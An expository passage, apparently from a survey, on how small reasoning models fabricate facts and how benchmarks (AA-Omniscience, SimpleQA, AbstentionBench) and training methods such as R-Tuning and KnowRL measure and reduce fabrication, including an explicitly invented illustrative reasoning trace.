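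The table shows the share of the 250 records in each condition. The last row counts any real paper with accurate details, whether or not it appeared in a journal, so it overlaps with the first row.

| Result | GPT-5.2, no thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | Gemini 3 Flash, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
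| Real paper, altered to look like one | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Accurate record of a real paper | 56.0% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 49.2% |

(One of the paper's tables puts GPT-5.2's inventions without thinking at 8.8%, but the counts in another give 20 out of 250, or 8.0%.)

In one altered record, a model with thinking cited Autoformer, a NeurIPS paper, as an IEEE journal article and made up the volume, issue and page range. A reader who searches for the title will find a real paper with the same authors and may not check further. The invented papers were often surveys, which are easy to make up because "a review" can be added to almost any topic.

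Niimi describes this as a trade-off in which thinking makes the models more obedient but less truthful. The figures support a milder version. GPT-5.2's conference papers and preprints, which broke the rule, fell by 62 points, while altered and invented records together rose by 9. Most of the rule-breaking papers must therefore have been replaced by something else, presumably real journal articles. GPT-5.2's share of fully accurate records rose, while Gemini's fell by 14 points. The rise in altered records is statistically significant for both models, but the rise in invented ones is significant only for Gemini.

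Both are large models, and Niimi did not examine their reasoning traces. A small model can recall fewer real journal articles, so it would probably alter or invent more under the same prompt.

### One invented premise in a valid argument

The following trace is invented. Suppose a small model has stored two facts about Port Ellery: the harbour board ran the lighthouse, and the town's power station opened in 1921. It has not stored the fact that the lighthouse switched to electric light in 1931.

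| Step | Text of the trace | True? | Result of a consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harbour board ran the lighthouse. | Yes | No conflict |
| 2 | The board received a grant for electric lighting in 1923. | No, invented | No conflict |
| 3 | Conversions of this kind usually took about a year. | Yes | No conflict |
| 4 | So the electric light came on in 1924. | No | Follows from steps 2 and 3 |
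| 5 | The power station opened in 1921, so the town had electricity by then. | Yes | Agrees with step 4 |
| 6 | The lighthouse switched to electric light in 1924. | No | Matches step 4 |

An internal consistency check would miss the error in step 2. It looks for statements that contradict each other and conclusions that don't follow, but the grant contradicts nothing and isn't a conclusion. The check would catch a slip in step 4, such as adding one year to 1923 and getting 1925. Here the reasoning is sound, and the error in step 2 carries through to the answer.

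Step 5 provides almost no independent support for the answer, because an opening date of 1921 is compatible with 1924, 1931 and every other year after 1921. The step would still raise the model's confidence, without making the answer any more likely than those other years.

The model could detect the invented grant if it had stored a conflicting fact, such as that the keepers were still filling oil lamps in 1928. A model with few stored facts will seldom have one that conflicts. Reasoning skill doesn't make up for this, because a model that reasons better would carry out steps 4 and 5 just as confidently.

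Uncertainty also gets lost during the reasoning. If step 2 had read "the board may have received a grant around 1923", a careful reasoner would have carried the "may" through to the answer. Because step 2 presents the grant as a fact, nothing later in the trace gives the model a reason to hedge.

### Medicine

Medical questions are a good test of reasoning that depends on facts, because a doctor who reasons well from a wrong belief about a drug still chooses the wrong drug. For *m1*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 196,000 medical questions and kept the 37,000 that neither the 7- nor the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could answer. They had DeepSeek-R1 write a reasoning trace for each question and used the 23,000 traces that reached the right answer as training data. The table shows accuracy across ten test sets and on the hardest of them, MedXpertQA.

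| Student | Training traces | Average accuracy | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | None | 51.3% | 12.2% |
| | 1,000 | 57.8% | 16.3% |
| | 23,000 | 60.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | None | 60.7% | 13.9% |
| | 1,000 | 68.2% | 25.5% |

A thousand traces can't contain much medical knowledge, so most of the initial gain from distillation must come from better use of facts the students had already stored. With 23,000 traces, the smaller student caught up with the larger student without trace training.

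Accuracy rose as Huang and colleagues allowed the students up to about 4,000 tokens, but could fall beyond that. They also forced the students to continue by replacing the marker that ends the trace with the word "Wait", a method that often leads to corrections in mathematics. In medicine it brought little benefit and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, because the student rechecked a correct answer against a false medical belief. The constructed trace has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues conclude from reading such cases that missing medical knowledge is what holds the students back.

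These scores don't show whether the students' premises were true. The training questions were ones that the original models had failed, so they likely involved facts the students lacked. Kang and colleagues found that training on such examples teaches a model to guess. Jiang and colleagues found that similar medical training made the reasoning steps less accurate even as the answers improved.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the two things separately. Its Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree with passages from medical textbooks, as judged by GPT-4o. Its Information Gain measures how far the steps lead towards the right answer:

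$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\text{PPL}_{i-1} - \text{PPL}_i\right) = \frac{\text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

PPL*ᵢ* is the perplexity of the right answer after step *i*, and *t* is the number of steps. Perplexity is low when a separate model assigns that answer a high probability. A step can lead towards the right answer while stating something false, so a trace can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

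The paper gives only the sum. Everything between the first and last terms cancels, which leaves the shorter form on the right. The score therefore depends only on those two terms and the number of steps. This is a weakness in the measure, because a longer trace with the same result always scores lower. The paper reports that fine-tuning cuts Information Gain by 38.9% on average, but this may be largely because fine-tuned models write more steps.

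The main experiment gave the same medical training to an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. These are averages over five medical tests:

| Starting model | Medical training | Accuracy | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 52.8% | 63.4% | 2.35 |
| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 64.2% | 2.35 |
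| DeepSeek's student | Fine-tuning | 38.1% | 56.5% | 2.25 |
| | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 31.5% | 54.3% | 2.31 |

DeepSeek's student was far less accurate, with a nearly equal reasoning score and a lower knowledge score. This fits the hypothesis that small models can reason fluently but lack knowledge. However, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* treats the two models as variants of the same base, when DeepSeek actually started its student from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics. The student may therefore have had less medical knowledge before it was trained on R1's traces. The accuracy gap is also two to three times as large as the knowledge gap, so false premises can't be the only cause. Together with the m1 results, this suggests that medical traces help a general model, but that a small model specialised in mathematics is a poor starting point for medicine.

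For the ordinary Qwen model, reinforcement learning without fine-tuning raised the Knowledge Index by more than 10 points, although it supplied only questions and a reward for right answers. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* argues that the model learned to avoid reasoning that contained errors. In its example, two versions of the model correctly link a patient's hearing loss to chemotherapy and have to name the drug. The fine-tuned version answers carboplatin and includes the false claim that the drug works by producing free radicals. The version with added reinforcement learning correctly answers cisplatin and leaves that claim out. If that explanation is right, the facts were already in the weights, and training made the model more likely to use them but could not have supplied a missing one.

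Specialised medical training doesn't reliably teach a small model to notice when a fact is missing. On *PhantomBench*'s invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B fabricated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B, trained further on biomedical text, fabricated 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model it is based on.

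## How often small reasoning models fabricate, and whether they know it

Most of the results so far count only right answers, so they don't distinguish a model that fabricates from one that declines. Some developers and testers also publish how many questions a model got wrong and how many it declined. Many small reasoning models fabricate answers to most of the questions they can't answer correctly, but others with just as little knowledge do so far less. A model's size predicts its knowledge much better than it predicts how often the model fabricates.

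### One name for two rates

A model's accuracy *a* connects its overall error rate *e*, out of all questions, with its conditional fabrication rate *h*, out of the questions it did not get right:

$$e = h\,(1 - a)$$

The overall and conditional rates are close for a model that knows few facts, but they can be far apart for one that knows many. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b has an overall rate of 91% and a conditional rate of 98%. In the March 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 56% of questions right and gave wrong answers to 91% of the rest, so its overall rate was 40%.

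The overall rate and the conditional rate are both called the "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses the term for the overall rate in the gpt-oss model card, while Jackson and colleagues, who built the AA-Omniscience test, use it for the conditional rate. People often confuse the two. For example, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a newsletter article, defines the AA-Omniscience rate as wrong answers over all answers, but then reports that Gemini 3 Pro was right 54% of the time and hallucinated 88% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of all answers.

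The overall rate matters most to a user who believes whatever a model writes. The conditional rate better measures how a model behaves when it lacks a fact, but it scores each model on a different set of questions, and a model with a lot of knowledge is scored only on the hardest ones.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. An automated process built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (the answer is 24.8). Models have no search tools. The prompt tells them that declining is better than a wrong answer and asks them to give the answer without explanation.

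A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *n* as the numbers of replies in those four groups, the score is

$$\text{Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + n}$$

A wrong answer therefore cancels a right one, and a refusal or a partial answer counts as zero.

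Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives Qwen3.5 4B an accuracy of 12.8% and a conditional rate of 80%. The model therefore answered about 70% of all the questions wrongly (80% of the 87.2% it didn't get right), and its index is 12.8 − 70, or about −57. In the original paper, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a conditional rate of 26%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and its index was about −6. Haiku answered only slightly more questions correctly than the Qwen model, but it gave less than a third as many wrong answers.

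With this penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, so a model that guessed only in those cases would have a positive index on average. Both small models fall short of that, Qwen3.5 4B by a long way. They might misjudge their chances, or answer despite judging them correctly. The prompt also doesn't give the size of the penalty, so a model can't work out the exact threshold.

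AA-Omniscience grades hedged answers more leniently than SimpleQA, which gives no credit for hedging a wrong guess. In one example from AA-Omniscience's grading instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it doesn't know, but that the answer could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, and this counts as not attempted. AA-Omniscience therefore comes closer to measuring fabrication, although a prompt that asks for only the answer leaves little room to hedge.

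### Models that know equally little

The clearest way to separate ignorance from fabrication is to compare models that know about the same amount. In an OpenAI article accompanying their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two such models, o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA. The table adds the two gpt-oss models from OpenAI's model card. Its last column is calculated from the others.

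| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Conditional fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The two mini models know about the same number of answers, but o4-mini gives almost three times as many wrong ones.

The two models' results also hint that a model can partly recognize which questions it would get wrong. o4-mini attempted 99% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini 48%. As a share of all questions, o4-mini's right answers were only 2 percentage points higher, while its wrong answers were 49 points higher. If both models can answer roughly the same questions correctly, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined almost exclusively questions it would have got wrong, which it couldn't have done by refusing at random. Its judgment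 is still far from reliable, since 26 of every 48 answers it gave were wrong.

By the same measure, gpt-oss-20b is no more prone to fabricate than o4-mini. It gives more wrong answers because it has learned fewer facts, and both models guess at almost everything they haven't learned.

The March 2026 results from Jackson and colleagues include more such pairs, at every model size. The "Wrong" column in the tables of their results below is calculated from the accuracy and the conditional rate.

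| Model | Right | Wrong | Conditional fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 38% | 42% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 9% | 85% | 93% |
| GLM-5, thinking | 27% | 25% | 34% |
| GLM-4.6, thinking | 27% | 69% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |

Llama 3.1 8B and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B have the same number of parameters and nearly the same accuracy, but Granite gives more than twice as many wrong answers.

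Llama's refusals also seem to be selective. It was right on about 17% of the questions where it gave a clearly right or wrong answer, compared with 9% for Granite, which answered nearly everything. If Llama had declined at random, it would have scored about 17% on the whole test by answering every question. That would match Qwen3 32B, which is unlikely for a model a quarter of the size. Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, was probably already more likely to decline questions it would have got wrong. The effect was weak, since more than four in five of its attempts were still wrong.

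A model's conditional rate can vary widely between tests. Claude 3 Haiku's was 21% on SimpleQA but 78% on AA-Omniscience. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, gpt-oss-20b answered 53% of the questions wrongly and 15.5% correctly, and the other 31% were neither. Its conditional rate there was 63%, far below its 98% on SimpleQA. The rate evidently depends heavily on the subject and wording of the questions, so a rate from one test shouldn't be assumed to hold on another, and two models' rates should be compared only when they come from the same test.

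### Size

If small size caused fabrication, the conditional rate should fall as models grow. The Qwen3.5 family offers a reasonable check, since one company released all of its models within weeks of each other. These are the March 2026 results with thinking switched on:

| Qwen3.5 model | Right | Wrong | Conditional fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 36% | 37% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 70% | 80% |
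| 9 billion | 15% | 70% | 82% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 63% | 80% |
| 35 billion (3 billion active) | 20% | 67% | 84% |
| 122 billion (10 billion active) | 25% | 64% | 85% |
| 397 billion (17 billion active) | 31% | 61% | 89% |

From 4 billion parameters upward, the overall error rate falls as models get larger, but the conditional rate rises. The largest model makes fewer errors because it knows more, not because it guesses less. A developer could truthfully report from this table that larger models hallucinate less, using the overall rate, or more, using the conditional rate.

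The smallest model may decline to answer because it detects its lack of knowledge, but the grader also counts an empty reply as not attempted, and small reasoning models often run out of tokens before they answer. Artificial Analysis reports that the 0.8-billion-parameter model used about 230 million tokens on a full set of tests, compared with 86 million for the 397-billion-parameter model.

In the previous generation of Qwen, too, skill improved with almost no gain in factual knowledge. The 4-billion-parameter model rose from 18 to 27 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Its accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose only from 12.7% to 12.8%, and its conditional rate fell from 84% to 80%.

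The largest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family has the highest conditional rate of fabrication. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes a mini version of the thinking model and a smaller, faster one called nano. On AA-Omniscience, the conditional rate at the high setting was 56% for nano, 54% for mini and 82% for the full model. For SimpleQA, Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a third-party table whose figures for the two mini models match OpenAI's, lists nano as 11% right and 31% wrong, and the full model as 55% right and 40% wrong. The full model gets five times as many questions right as nano but also gives more wrong answers, and its conditional rate is 89%, compared with 35% for nano.

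Kalai and colleagues offer a reason why being small might help a model recognize what it doesn't know. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. This is plausible when a model knows nothing about a subject, but a small model usually knows some facts about a subject and lacks others. It may have stored when a few famous lighthouses switched to electric light, which is enough to make the Port Ellery question look like one it can answer. A large model has the same difficulty with more obscure lighthouses.

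Very small models don't reliably decline to answer either. In the March results, Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 had a conditional rate of 32%, but the rate was 92% for Qwen3 0.6B with thinking on and 99% for Gemma 3 4B, the highest on the list.

Newer results show the same pattern. On the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues published in September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B without reasoning (1%) and a 3-billion-parameter model called G9v3-3B (12%) had the lowest conditional rates. The 1% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In October a new version of the test dropped the questions that had become too easy, so most scores fell. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first, with an index of 54 and a conditional rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and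 only about 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but it still often guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its index of 46 means that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which is roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right.

The conditional rate can also rise from one version of a model to the next. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports that Alibaba's largest model kept an accuracy of about 31% while its conditional rate rose from 23% to 40%. Artificial Analysis (2026) found a lower conditional rate for Inkling Small than for the much larger Inkling (57% against 63%). Inkling Small had the worse index only because it answered fewer questions correctly.

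### Training

If size doesn't explain the differences, training is the obvious candidate. The closest test is to compare models built on the same weights. Several developers have trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further. It is not a small model, but all the versions in this table started with the same facts. The results are from March 2026.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Conditional fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|
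| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B (NVIDIA) | 16.5% | 57.5% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 19.4% | 60.2% | 75% |
| Hermes 4 70B, thinking off | 18.2% | 65.6% | 80% |
| Hermes 4 70B, thinking on | 23.3% | 73.2% | 95% |

Further training caused both large increases and large decreases in the conditional rate. With thinking on, Hermes 4's share of correct answers was about 4 points higher than that of Meta's own version, and its share of wrong answers was 13 points higher. This fits the worry that reasoning training makes a model recall a little more and fabricate a lot more.

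DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model, don't fit this pattern. R1 answered 31% of the questions correctly and V3 25%, but both had a conditional rate of about 89%. The reasoning training therefore seems not to have changed R1's tendency to guess, which was already very high.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of distillation. Hermes 4 differs from Meta's version in all of its training data, not only in whether it learned from reasoning traces. The OpenAI pair shows that a model can know little and still decline to answer, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini or a full account of how it trained them, so we can't tell which change caused the difference between them. Qwen3.5 models of different sizes may have had different amounts of distillation. A low fabrication rate might also come from data that taught a model to refuse, which a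 developer could have added to any of these models with or without a teacher. Attributing fabrication to distillation would require testing one student model before and after distillation, and these results don't include such a test.

Claude 4.5 Haiku answers only slightly more AA-Omniscience questions correctly than either gpt-oss-20b or Qwen3.5 4B but fabricates far less, so a small reasoning model doesn't have to fabricate as often as those two do.

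### Longer thinking

Some models let the user choose how long they think. This changes neither the weights nor the training, so it avoids most of those problems. Here are three models at different settings in the March 2026 results:

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Conditional fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 18% | 72% | 88% |
| | Medium | 22% | 33% | 42% |
| | High | 24% | 41% | 54% |
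| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 14% | 74% | 87% |
| | High | 16% | 79% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 16% | 66% | 78% |
| | High | 22% | 72% | 91% |

Going from minimal to medium thinking more than halved GPT-5 mini's wrong answers. The trace seems to help that model detect that it lacks an answer. Going from medium to high raised right answers by about 2 points and wrong answers by 8. Going from low to high added nearly four wrong answers for every extra right one (before rounding) for gpt-oss-20b, and one for every extra right one for gpt-oss-120b.

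A likely explanation is that a longer trace produces more candidate answers, and the model gives one of them when it would otherwise not have answered. Sometimes that candidate is a fact the model learned but had trouble recalling. In a small model, it is more often a fabrication, because the model never learned the fact.

In models that offer both modes, turning on thinking has mixed effects on the conditional rate. It cut the rate from 92% to 75% in Qwen3 14B, raised it from 74% to 80% in Qwen3.5 27B, and barely changed it in Claude 4.5 Haiku (25% and 26%). Accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points in all three.

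All of these rates cover only final answers. A model that declines to answer may still have invented several facts in its reasoning trace. OpenAI warns developers that gpt-oss's traces can contain hallucinated content, because it deliberately did not train them directly, and advises against showing them to users unfiltered.

### Asking a model how sure it is

An abstention test records only whether a model's doubt was strong enough for it to decline. Researchers can learn more by asking for a number. They then compare stated confidence with accuracy, usually through the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

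$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

where *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, *n* is the total, acc*_b* is the share of the group that is right and conf*_b* is its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 24 of them right (40%), then gives 40 answers at 30% confidence and gets 12 right (30%). The second group is perfectly calibrated and the first is off by 50 points, so the error is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.30.

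A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't show which answers it made up. For example, a model that is right 7% of the time and gives every answer 7% confidence has an error of zero, but its scores can't be used to pick out the right answers. Researchers often also report the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 50% if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 100% if every right answer receives more confidence than every wrong one. A model needs to do well on this measure to decline the questions it would get wrong.

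*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), the classic study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, tested ordinary language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In another test, models proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. Performance generally improved with size. The trained predictions carried over in part to new kinds of questions, but were poorly calibrated there. The study is old and its models did not write long reasoning traces, but it established that a model can hold usable information about its own knowledge. Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA results also show that calibration improves with size.

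This seems to conflict with the abstention results, where larger models often guess more. The two results can both be true if a large model is better at judging its chances of being right but has not learned to act on that judgment. Calibration measures how accurate the judgment is, while the conditional rate also depends on how the model was trained to act when it is unsure.

The most encouraging result for reasoning models comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), in which Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons, and their calibration improved as the trace went on. The researchers credit habits such as trying another approach and backtracking, because removing them from the traces made calibration worse. Non-reasoning models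 also became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to think in the same slow way.

That makes sense when a model weighs several candidate answers and none stands out. It would help less in the Port Ellery trace, where the invented grant is stated as fact and everything after it is consistent with it. Distillation also has no consistent effect. Yao and colleagues found worse calibration in their distilled models, while Jiang and colleagues found better calibration but more false steps.

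*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright, because the answer is unknown or because the question omits essential information or rests on a false premise. Across the 20 models tested, larger models were little better at abstaining. Reasoning fine-tuning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the decline occurred even in mathematics and science, the fields such training focuses on. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem.

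Most of those questions have no good answer for anybody, so recognising them is a different skill from detecting that the model's own weights lack a fact such as a date, and a model could be good at only one of the two. The results are still compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who asked for a confidence figure every time, whereas *AbstentionBench* tests what a model does without that prompt. A reasoning model may put its chances of being right at 20% if a user asks, but otherwise state the same answer without any warning.

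## Training a small reasoner to say it does not know

OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declines to answer about half of the questions in SimpleQA, shows that developers can train a model to abstain. Researchers have tried to do the same for small open models by labelling the questions a student can't answer, rewarding statements that a source supports, and rewarding accurate confidence. All three methods reduce errors. On obscure subjects, though, the students seem to learn mainly to answer less often, rather than to recognize which of their answers are wrong.

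### Labels from the student's own answers

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, described an early version of the labelling method:

1. Before any fine-tuning, the student answers every question in a training set once.
2. The developer marks a question as certain if the answer is right and as uncertain if it is wrong.
3. After each question, the developer writes the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure".
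4. The student trains on the result for one pass.

One answer is a crude test, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. In a variant, the student answers each question ten times, and the developer calculates how much the answers vary:

$$u = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of the ten replies that gave answer *a*. If all ten agree, *u* is 0, and if they are all different, *u* is 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest *u* count as uncertain. This sorting needs no answer key, and it gave better results in 8 of 12 comparisons. It would still wrongly count a question about Port Ellery as certain if the student answered 1924 every time.

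In the main version of R-Tuning, the student still trains on correct answers that it doesn't know, and examples like these taught models to guess in experiments by Kang and colleagues. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem with PaLM 2 by replacing such answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 36% of questions correctly, compared with the roughly 25% expected if it had declined the same number at random, so it had learned something about which answers it didn't know.

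The labels also have to reflect the gaps in the student's knowledge, not the teacher's. In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) illustrate the risk of relying on a teacher's answers. They trained DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one, with R1's output as the preferred answers. On 300 SimpleQA questions, the student's right answers rose from 5 to 12, but its wrong answers rose from 234 to 264 and its refusals fell from 61 to 24.

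On-policy distillation doesn't remove this problem, since the student's text is still judged by what the teacher knows. According to *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab trained an early version of Inkling-Small partly this way, with the larger Inkling as teacher. After more reinforcement learning, Inkling-Small overtook Inkling on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines (31.6% against 29.7%). Inkling kept its lead in knowledge and factuality, perhaps only because it is much larger.

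### Rewards for supported facts

Reinforcement learning can also act on the reasoning trace. Li and Ng (2025) compared six reasoning models with six ordinary counterparts in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, the preprint of *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. The reasoning models did worse on all three tests of truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, R1 answered 45% of the questions truthfully, compared with 53% for V3. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 7%, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

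The small students probably fabricate less than their scores suggest. HaluEval, another of the tests, only asks the model to choose the correct answer from two, so guessing would score about 50%. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 11.6%. Unfinished or unusable replies could explain a score that far below chance, but a lack of knowledge can't.

Li and Ng give three reasons why rewarding only final answers might increase fabrication. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right.

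- **Noisy updates.** If *p* is small, most attempts earn nothing and a rare success causes a large update. Relative to its average, the update varies by √((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is about 10 when *p* is 1% and 1 when *p* is 50%.
- **Forced variety.** To find a right answer at all, the model has to keep trying many different ones, and most of these have no support.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so training never moves it away from that answer.

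These arguments better explain why such training might fail to remove fabrication than why it would add any. They also don't apply to the four of the six reasoning models that DeepSeek trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

Li and Ng's remedy scores each sentence of the trace. A checking model compares the sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question and gives it +1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average is added to the reward for the final answer. The training algorithm then adjusts *A*, the attempt's score relative to its siblings, separately for each sentence:

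$$\hat{A} = \begin{cases} |A| & \text{if the passages support the sentence} \\ -|A| & \text{if they contradict it} \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Training therefore makes true sentences more probable and contradicted ones less probable, whether or not the attempt succeeds. But a sentence that invents a 1923 grant to the harbour board would probably score 0, because no passage is likely to mention such a grant. If the final answer happened to be right, training would still make that sentence more probable.

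Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Its score rose from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 83% on HaluEval and from 36% to 76% on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data gave smaller gains on HaluEval and MATH-500, the two tests on which they compared the methods. Their method did not visibly weaken the model's reasoning, but it did not produce a strong reasoner either. The trained model solved 17% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 56% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Li and Ng did not try to reduce fabrication in a model that had already been distilled.

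Ren and colleagues did. They started from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student and from Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Their reward has three parts:

| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Final answer | +2 if right, +1 for a refusal, −1 if wrong |
| Facts in the trace | The share that a knowledge base supports, from 0 to 1 |
| Format | +1 if correct, −1 if not |

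GPT-4o mini splits the trace into single facts and checks whether each one is supported. An invented grant lowers the share of supported facts even if no source contradicts it, so it counts against the model, unlike in Li and Ng's method.

If the knowledge base supports three of the six statements in the Port Ellery trace that answered 1924, and the formatting is correct, the trace scores −1 for the wrong answer, 0.5 for the supported statements and 1 for the formatting, a total of 0.5. A trace that mentions only the two facts the model has stored and ends in "I don't know" scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Ignoring the score for supported statements, guessing beats declining only if 2*p* − (1 − *p*) is more than 1, so the chance of a correct guess, *p*, must be above two-thirds.

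The reward still has a gap, because a lucky right answer with no supported facts earns 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, the same as a refusal with a perfect trace.

### Errors avoided and answers lost

The counts below are calculated from percentages that Ren and colleagues report for samples of 300 questions. Chinese SimpleQA is a similar test with questions in Chinese.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
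|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student, SimpleQA | 5 → 5 | 234 → 173 | 61 → 122 |
| DeepSeek's student, Chinese SimpleQA | 18 → 20 | 205 → 175 | 77 → 105 |
| Skywork, SimpleQA | 7 → 6 | 229 → 181 | 64 → 113 |
| Skywork, Chinese SimpleQA | 27 → 22 | 201 → 157 | 72 → 121 |

The last row has the clearest trade-off. Skywork gave 5 fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, the model's total went from 27 − 201*c* to 22 − 157*c*, which is an improvement if *c* is greater than 5/44, or about 0.11. With a penalty of one point, the total rises from −174 to −135. The conditional fabrication rate fell from 74% to 56%.

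But the model barely improved at choosing which questions to decline. Before training, it was right on 27 of the 228 questions it tried. Declining 49 of those at random would have removed about 6 right answers and 43 wrong ones, which is almost exactly what happened. The other rows look much the same, and with so few right answers, small differences between them could be due to chance.

Random refusals work well on these tests because nearly every attempt is wrong. On questions that the model usually gets right, they would eliminate far more correct answers. The PaLM 2 experiment, in which the model declined much more selectively, used easier questions that resembled its training data.

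Most of the benefit on SimpleQA probably comes from rewarding the model for declining to answer, rather than from checking the trace. Ren and colleagues also tested TruthRL, a method that scores a refusal below a right answer but above a wrong one. It cut the DeepSeek student's wrong answers on SimpleQA from 234 to 183, close to the 173 with fact-checking. But on Chinese SimpleQA, the student gave only 11 right answers with TruthRL, compared with 20.

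Neither model shows a consistent loss of reasoning ability. DeepSeek's student fell from 40.9% to 36.9% on GPQA Diamond but solved one more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Skywork improved on both, from 37.4% to 42.4% on GPQA and from 8 to 11 AIME problems.

### Long answers

In a long answer, a model can leave out a doubtful claim without declining the whole question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) begins by testing reasoning models on six sets of prompts that call for long answers. Web searches supported 45% of the claims made by R1, compared with 55% for its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. The figures were 38% for QwQ-32B and 51% for its counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B.

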